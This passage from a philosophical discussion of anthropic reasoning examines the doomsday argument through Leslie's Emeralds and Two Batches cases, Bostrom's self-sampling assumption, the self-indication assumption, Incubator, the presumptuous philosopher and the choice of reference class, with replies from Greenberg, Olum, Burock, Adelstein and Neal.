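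However, the prediction doesn't follow. If your joining date is a random draw from an organisation's lifetime of T years, every year in that lifetime has probability 1/T. As long as you have already joined and the organisation still exists, an early date is no stronger evidence of a short lifetime than a late one. The assumption therefore predicts no correlation among the organisations he describes.

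### Green balls instead of people

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, replaces the people in Emeralds with objects. One group contains three green balls and another contains five thousand. You have one of the balls but don't know which group it came from. Most people would say the larger group, and counting the balls gives that answer a probability of 5,000/5,003, as in Emeralds. Burock concludes that the difficulty is how to assign credences when nobody has specified the selection process, and that it has nothing to do with observers. He calls it the Indeterminate Selection Problem.

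He points out that statisticians already weight groups by size in cases where observers play no special role. Suppose the gaps between buses last 8 minutes or 16 minutes, equally often. If you arrive at a random moment, you are twice as likely to arrive during a long gap as a short one. Your expected wait is therefore 6 minutes 40 seconds, rather than 6 minutes, which is half the average gap.

So far this criticizes only the label. A rule that works for balls as well as people may deserve a more general name, but that is no reason to doubt what it implies about people. Another of Burock's examples is a stronger challenge to the verdict. One box holds a single marble and another holds a hundred. If someone picks a box by tossing a fair coin and then shows you a marble from it, the probability that it came from the fuller box is 1/2. If she instead picks at random from all 101 marbles, the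 probability is 100/101. Greenberg makes a similar point about England, where most people live in towns. If you choose a spot on the map at random and find the nearest person, that person will probably live in the countryside. By analogy, if you were selected by first choosing one of the two centuries at random and then one of its recipients, you should be only 50% confident that you live in the later century.

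The figure of 5,000/5,003 is less secure for the balls than it looks, because your green ball could have reached you in either way. One ball came to your attention and the other 5,002 did not, so it makes sense to ask why. In Emeralds, however, all 5,003 recipients can wonder about their own century, and nobody had to choose one of them for the question to arise. Bostrom makes a related distinction in *Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning?*, the book's eighth chapter. Another person's observation has to reach you before you can use it as evidence, and the way it reaches you may be selective, whereas your own observations need no such step. To make the balls a close parallel, we would have to give each ball to a different person and let everyone guess, which would be the same setup as Emeralds.

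Someone who still insisted on 50% would have to assign a credence of 1/6 to being each early recipient and 1/10,000 to being each later one. She would then think herself about 1,667 times more likely to be a particular early recipient than a particular later one, which nothing in her evidence supports. This reply relies on indifference between the recipients, and Burock is right that indifference needs a defence. But he gives no reason to favour some recipients over others, so his criticism is a stronger objection to the label than to the verdict.

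Burock also argues that observers whose experiences are indistinguishable can't count as separate outcomes, just as a thousand indistinguishable marbles would count as only one. This is hard to reconcile with his own example, in which he counts 5,003 green balls without saying how to tell them apart.

### Firm plans and open futures

Leslie specifies a firm plan in Two Batches, and the emerald experiment also follows a plan. Firmness matters to him because he thinks the doomsday argument is weaker if the future is open. Franceschi quotes a 1993 article in which Leslie considers an objection "potentially much stronger" than others, that in an indeterministic world nothing has yet settled how many humans there will be. In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument*, Leslie (2008) repeated that the argument may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in such a world.

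Bostrom disagreed. In his 2001 reply to Greenberg, he supposes that a quantum event with two equally probable outcomes determines whether there will be 200 billion or 200 trillion humans in total. He says that if you learn that about 60 billion people were born before you, you should become highly confident that the total isn't 200 trillion. By his rule, your credence in the smaller total rises from 50% to about 99.9%. He doesn't say whether the event has already happened, but the calculation is the same either way.

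Emeralds can show what is at stake if we make the plan less firm. Take the version in Bostrom's thesis, where the recipients are the only observers who ever exist, and suppose that a fair coin decides whether the later five thousand will live at all. The organisers won't toss it until the first three have their emeralds. You learn that you are one of those three. Since the coin is fair and still untossed, 1/2 seems the obvious credence in heads, the outcome on which the others will live. But with every recipient in the reference class, the probability of being one of the first three was 3/5,003 on heads and 1 on tails. Your credence in heads should therefore be

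(3/5,003 × 1/2) / (3/5,003 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 3/5,006

or about 0.06%. Leslie's reservation about indeterminism looks reasonable here, since few people would bet at those odds on a coin that nobody has tossed.

The result changes if the reference class also includes billions of people without emeralds in both centuries, and the coin decides only whether five thousand of the later ones receive emeralds. The total number of people is the same on heads and tails, so learning that you are one of the first three leaves your credence in heads at 1/2. Before you learn that, you should be 5,000/5,006, or 99.88%, confident that you are in the later century, because you are far more likely to hold an emerald if there are 5,003 of them than if there are three. Bostrom had noticed in 1996 that people who exist regardless of a coin toss can affect the result in this way. In the book's version of Emeralds,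 where such people may exist, the verdict hardly depends on whether the plan is firm. The plan's firmness matters more in Two Batches, where cancelling the second batch would mean that five thousand people never live.

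## Do the two cases support the doomsday argument?

The doomsday argument applies the self-sampling assumption to the whole of human history. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom works through a version with only two possible totals: either 200 billion humans will ever live, or 200 trillion will. Suppose that, from what you know about wars, asteroids and other dangers, your credence is 5% in the smaller total and 95% in the larger. Your birth rank is about 60 billion. If the reference class contains every human who will ever live, the probability of having that exact rank is 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion on the larger. The rank is therefore 1,000 times more probable on the smaller total, and Bayes' theorem gives

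P(200 billion | your rank) = (0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.98

The posterior depends heavily on the prior. Someone who started with a one-in-a-million credence in the smaller total would end up at only about 0.1%. Leslie therefore presents the argument as a reason to raise our estimate of the risk, whatever it was, and to work harder to reduce that risk.

Leslie used Emeralds to defend the doomsday argument, but in Emeralds you know that the large later group exists and conclude that you are probably in it, whereas in the doomsday argument you know that you are early and conclude that there will probably be no large later group. The doomsday argument also differs from both Dungeon and Emeralds because the number of people who ever live depends on which hypothesis is true, and because we have always known our approximate birth rank.

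### When the number of people is in doubt

The coin-toss version of Emeralds shows how much it matters that the total number of people is uncertain. The recipients are the only people who ever exist, and the later five thousand exist only if a fair coin lands heads. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, learning that you are in the early century raises your credence that the later group never exists from 50% to about 99.94%.

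The self-indication assumption removes this shift. Before you know your century, it weights heads by 5,003 people and tails by three, so you should be about 99.94% confident that the later group does live. You then learn that you are one of the first three, which had a probability of 3/5,003 on heads and 1 on tails:

P(heads | early) = (5,003 × 3/5,003) / (5,003 × 3/5,003 + 3 × 1) = 1/2

In the original cases, the total number of observers is the same under every hypothesis, so the self-indication assumption doesn't change the answers. Someone who accepts the usual answers to Dungeon and Emeralds can therefore still accept or reject the assumption.

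Bostrom describes a situation in which a fixed total number of people cancels the doomsday shift without that assumption. Suppose you know that the universe contains a million civilisations of 200 billion people each and a million of 200 trillion, and you wonder which kind humanity is. If all these people are in your reference class, finding that you are human favours the larger kind by a factor of 1,000, because a large civilisation has 1,000 times as many members. Finding that you are among the first 200 billion humans favours the smaller kind by the same factor, so your probability returns to 5%. This situation resembles Emeralds more closely than the doomsday argument does, since the same people exist on either hypothesis.

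Bostrom wrote Incubator to extend his rule to cases where the total number of people is uncertain. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. On tails, it creates one man with a black beard. On heads, it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white. You wake in the dark, knowing all this. When the lights come on, you see that your beard is black. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* compares three ways of reasoning, which also apply to the coin-toss version of Emeralds. In both cases, tails is the outcome with fewer people.

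| Rule | Incubator: tails, in the dark | Incubator: tails, after seeing a black beard | Emeralds: tails, century unknown | Emeralds: tails, known to be early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the coin's known chance | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Self-sampling assumption alone | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 99.94% |
| Both assumptions | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.06% | 1/2 |

Bostrom rejects the first rule because a white beard would prove that the coin landed heads, and if one possible observation would raise your credence in heads, the other must lower it. This is a good argument against staying at 1/2 throughout, but it doesn't favour one of the other two rules over the other, because under both of them seeing a black beard raises your credence in tails. Bostrom needs a separate reason to start at 1/2 rather than 1/3.

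Incubator also makes the choice of reference class matter in a new way. If the machine would have put a rock in the second room instead of a white-bearded man, Bostrom thinks your credence in tails should stay at 1/2, because you could not have been the rock. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, finds this kind of dependence suspicious. He imagines that God creates ten humans on heads, and the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees on tails. You know you are human. On Bostrom's rule, you should be 99% confident of heads if chimpanzees are in your reference class, and 50% confident if they aren't. Olum objects that you would need to know about the intellect of chimpanzees to judge a coin toss, even though you already know you aren't a chimpanzee.

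### Would you have existed anyway?

In the London Review of Books, Greenberg objects that nobody selected us at random, and adds that the doomsday argument must meet a further condition. Suppose you draw number 3 from an urn that holds either 10 or 100 balls, numbered from 1. The draw is evidence for 10 balls, but only because ball 3 would certainly be among them. Greenberg calls this requirement the in-the-pool condition. If the 10 balls could instead have any ten of the numbers from 1 to 100, ball 3 would have a 1/10 chance of being in the urn and, if it was there, a 1/10 chance of being drawn. Its overall chance of being drawn would be 1/100, the same as with 100 balls, so the draw would not be evidence for either number.

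Greenberg argues that the doomsday argument cannot assume both that you would have existed however long human history lasts and that you could have had any rank in it. If you could have had any rank in a long history, you might not have existed in a short one. If the first 100 billion people would be the same individuals however long history lasts, then you, as one of them, were certain to be early, so your rank is no evidence of how many people will ever live.

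The smaller chance of being in the urn has the same effect here as the self-indication assumption, which makes your existence less probable when there are fewer people. The doomsday argument needs an intermediate case, in which you were certain to exist but not certain to be early. One of Olum's experiments has this form. If a coin lands heads, the experimenter puts you and nine other people into ten rooms at random. If it lands tails, she puts you and 999 others into a thousand rooms. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, you should be 99% confident that the coin landed heads. Both conditions hold here, but only because the experimenter guaranteed you a place. She could not have guaranteed one to everybody in the thousand rooms, because most of them would have had no place if the coin had landed heads.

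Bostrom would not accept that such a guarantee is necessary. He thinks you should reason as if you were a random draw from the people who actually exist, not from those who might have existed, because only actual people ever think of themselves as samples. You therefore take your existence for granted and leave its probability on each hypothesis out of the calculation. This position is consistent, but it amounts to rejecting the self-indication assumption, and neither Dungeon nor Emeralds gives any reason to do that.

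### A birth rank we have always known

Bostrom supports his answer to Incubator by imagining that you don't know your beard colour at first and asking what you should believe once you learn it. To use the same method for the doomsday argument, he looks for a situation in which you don't know your birth rank but have all your other relevant evidence. The method also requires you to agree that it would be rational, in that situation, to assign the probabilities the doomsday argument uses.

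You can easily imagine knowing everything except your beard colour, but birth rank is harder to isolate because the evidence behind your prior would reveal much about it. To estimate the risk of nuclear war, for example, you have to know that nuclear weapons exist, which tells you that you live late enough in history to rule out most early ranks.

Bostrom tries to avoid this problem with a case involving extraterrestrials. Suppose scientists become convinced that humanity is one of a million similar intelligent species. You then have no idea of your rank among all observers, so you apply the self-sampling assumption and spread your credence over the possible ranks. Later the scientists discover that humans are alone. Your rank turns out to be about 60 billion, and the doomsday calculation seems to follow.

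Bostrom himself explains why this fails. Throughout the story you knew that you were roughly the 60 billionth human, even when you didn't know how many members of other species came before you. You could therefore have spread your credence evenly over humanity's place among the species while keeping your own place within humanity fixed. In that case, learning that humans are alone gives you no evidence about how many more humans there will be. Bostrom leaves open whether a better scenario exists. Until someone describes one, he considers the argument inconclusive, and people who don't already share its probabilities are free to reject them.

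In a more recent example, from *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (Adelstein 2024), someone else has the missing ignorance. Adam, the first human, doesn't know that he is the first or what year it is. He thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants and that he has enough to bring the total number of people to 10 billion. A voice from the heavens then tells him that he is Adam. If he rejects the self-indication assumption, this news favours a childless Adam by a factor of 10 billion. Now suppose instead that he will have those descendants unless twenty fair coins, not yet tossed, all land heads. By the same reasoning, he should be about 99.99% confident that they will all land heads, although the chance of that is less than one in a million.

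This Adam really didn't know his birth rank, so he can't avoid the argument in the way Bostrom leaves open to us. But few people would accept his conclusion about the coins. Adelstein takes the example as evidence for the self-indication assumption, under which Adam would assign the ordinary odds.

### Cancelling the shift

With Bostrom's figures for humanity, the self-indication assumption first reduces your credence in the smaller total from 5% to about 0.005%, because the larger total has 1,000 times as many people. Your birth rank then favours the smaller total by a factor of 1,000, which restores the 5%. The two adjustments cancel for any pair of totals, because your existence multiplies the weight of a hypothesis with N people by N, and your rank, which has probability 1/N under that hypothesis, divides it by N.

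Olum's main argument for the assumption starts from a judgement like the one about Emeralds. If God creates one group of ten people and another of a thousand, everyone in the dispute agrees that, before you learn your room number, you should think you are probably in the larger group. Olum thinks you should reason the same way if God tosses a coin to decide which group to create. In effect, he extends the judgement about Emeralds from people who exist to people who might have existed.

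He also points to a sudden jump in Bostrom's results. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten billion people if it lands tails and N people if it lands heads. You know N but not your room number. Without the self-indication assumption, your credence in heads is 1/2 for every N from ten billion down to one, but zero when N is zero. With the assumption, it falls gradually to zero as N decreases. Bostrom used a similar appeal to gradual change in Dungeon, so he can't dismiss this argument as irrelevant. Bostrom can reply that zero is a special case, since your existence rules out heads only if nobody would have existed on heads.

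The drawback of the self-indication assumption is clearest when you don't know your birth rank. In Bostrom's example of the presumptuous philosopher, physicists have narrowed their search to two theories they consider equally plausible. T1 implies a trillion trillion observers and T2 a trillion trillion trillion. As the physicists prepare a simple experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because T2 is already a trillion times more likely to be true. Bostrom finds this absurd. Knowing our rank within the human species doesn't cancel the philosopher's argument, because we don't know our rank among all observers. In the limiting case, the self-indication assumption would make you certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers.

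Olum accepts the philosopher's reasoning if the theories are equally likely before anyone counts observers. He adds that we might reasonably give a theory a lower prior the larger the universe it proposes, which could cancel the effect. Adelstein points out that nobody should be completely certain of the self-indication assumption, so even its supporters should take the experiment seriously. In his view, the philosopher uses her existence as evidence about what the world was already like, as we use present records as evidence about Caesar, whereas Adam predicts future coin tosses from what their results would bring about.

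That distinction makes the philosopher's reasoning less strange, but a trillion-to-one preference for T2 is no easier to believe. In *The Noonday Argument*, Lacki (2021) finds both sides presumptuous. He notes that on the self-indication assumption, we should start out thinking that humanity is at least 10²⁰ times more likely to fill the galaxy than to go extinct in 2100. On the self-sampling assumption with a wide reference class, the odds against large populations are so extreme that if astronomers reported a galaxy-spanning civilisation, we would have to conclude that they had faked the data.

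### Different reference classes at different moments

Bostrom rejects the self-indication assumption. He instead blocks the doomsday argument by replacing observers with observer-moments in the book's tenth chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*. He proposes that you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. Observer-moments with different information may belong to different classes.

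He returns to Incubator to show how this works. Each man now spends one hour in the dark and one hour in the light, and each hour counts as one observer-moment. If all the observer-moments share a class, half of them belong to a man who knows his beard is black if the coin lands tails, and a quarter do if it lands heads. Once you see that your beard is black, your credence in tails is 2/3, as before. But if the moments in the dark form one class and the moments in which a man knows his beard is black form another, your credence in tails stays at 1/2, because every member of your class knows that he has a black beard, whichever way the coin landed.

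This seems to contradict Bostrom's own argument that a black beard must be evidence for tails. He answers that the man who sees his beard both gains and loses information. The man can no longer correctly think "this is a moment at which I don't know my beard colour", and "this" now refers to a different moment. He therefore need not simply update the credences he had in the dark.

The drawback of this answer is that your credences become predictable. In the dark, you have a 1/4 chance of finding that your beard is white and becoming certain of heads, and a 3/4 chance of finding that it is black and staying at 1/2. Your average later credence in heads is therefore 5/8, although your present credence is 1/2. Adelstein, discussing a similar view, calls this "the probabilistic version of heads I win, tails we're even". Bostrom claims only that rationality permits the separate classes, and that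 the strange consequences of a universal class are a reason to use them.

### How wide should the class be?

The narrowest reference class is the minimal one, which contains only observer-moments subjectively indistinguishable from your own. It blocks the doomsday argument completely. Everyone in this class knows that their birth rank is about 60 billion, whatever the total number of humans, so the rank is no evidence about the total and your credence in a total of 200 billion stays at 5%.

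Unfortunately, the minimal reference class also prevents the inference in Two Batches. If you know that you are female, the class contains only women, so your credence that the large batch is female stays at 1/2 instead of rising to 99.94%.

The minimal class also brings back the problem of Big Worlds, and Bostrom rejects it for that reason. If your class contains only people who see 2.7 kelvin, your measurement can't favour the theory on which nearly everyone sees 2.7 over the theory on which almost nobody does. He adds a simpler example, Blackbeards and Whitebeards, with two equally probable theories. T1 implies that two of three people have black beards and one has a white beard, and T2 implies the reverse. You know that your beard is black. Your credence in T1 should be 2/3 if the class includes all three people, but 1/2 if you use the minimal class.

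Bostrom therefore needs a reference class that includes at least some people with different evidence. In the final chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, he argues that cosmology requires widening the class only slightly, but that the doomsday argument requires also including people of the distant future, who may have very different beliefs and even different kinds of brain.

Two Batches falls between these extremes. The reference class must contain both people who know they are male and people who know they are female, but it need not include everyone who will ever live. One can therefore accept Leslie's answer and still reject the doomsday argument. However, we lack a reason to draw the boundary there, other than the wish to get both results.

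Bostrom suggests one possible reason, though only as an idea worth exploring. People might belong to the same class if they apply the same rule to the same uncertainty. Men and women in Two Batches are both unsure which batch is large, so they share a class. A person with a birth rank of 100 trillion would know that the total isn't 200 billion, so she doesn't need the rule and can be left out. This works when there are only two possible totals. But if the total could also be 2 trillion, someone with a birth rank of one trillion would know that it isn't 200 billion but still be unsure which of the other two is right. If that uncertainty puts her and others like her in your class, the class has 200 billion members if the total is 200 billion and 2 trillion members if it is either of the others, so your rank favours the smallest total by a factor of ten. As more possible totals are added, more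 of the doomsday shift returns.

Bostrom suspects that the choice of reference class will always be partly subjective, like the choice of a prior, about which reasonable people can also disagree within limits. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, rejects the comparison. He argues that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas the choice of a reference class expresses, if anything, an ethical judgement. On his view, whether we would count descendants with computers in their brains as human should not affect how likely we think they are to colonise the galaxy.

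Neal also shows that narrow reference classes can make people with the same information disagree. In his example, experimenters wake Beauty on Monday, and again on Tuesday only if a fair coin lands tails. She never remembers an earlier waking. A prince sleeps in the same room under the same conditions, except that they wake him on both days however the coin lands. When he wakes and finds Beauty awake, he should give heads a credence of 1/3, since she was certain to be awake if the coin landed tails but had only a 1/2 chance if it landed heads. If Beauty's class contains only her own awakenings, her credence in heads is 1/2. The two can discuss everything they know and still disagree. Bostrom could make them agree by asking them to share a class, but each companion of this kind requires a wider class, which makes the doomsday argument harder to avoid.

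Neal's alternative doesn't use reference classes. You condition on the fact that someone exists with exactly your memories, and ignore the fact that this person is you. In Two Batches, a woman with your memories is 5,000/3 times more likely to exist if the large batch is female, which gives Leslie's answer of 99.94%. In the doomsday case, someone with your memories and your birth rank is equally likely to exist under either total number of humans, so your credence stays at 5%. Bostrom's intermediate reference class was meant to give these same results.

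But the method usually agrees with the two assumptions used together, so it too favours theories with more observers and is open to the presumptuous philosopher objection. It also depends on your memories being unique. Neal estimates that a duplicate of them would probably require a universe about 10 to the power of 30 billion times larger than the part we can see, and he mostly confines his argument to universes smaller than that. Bostrom's problem about the temperature of space arises in universes large enough to contain every possible observer, where someone with your exact memories exists whichever theory is true.
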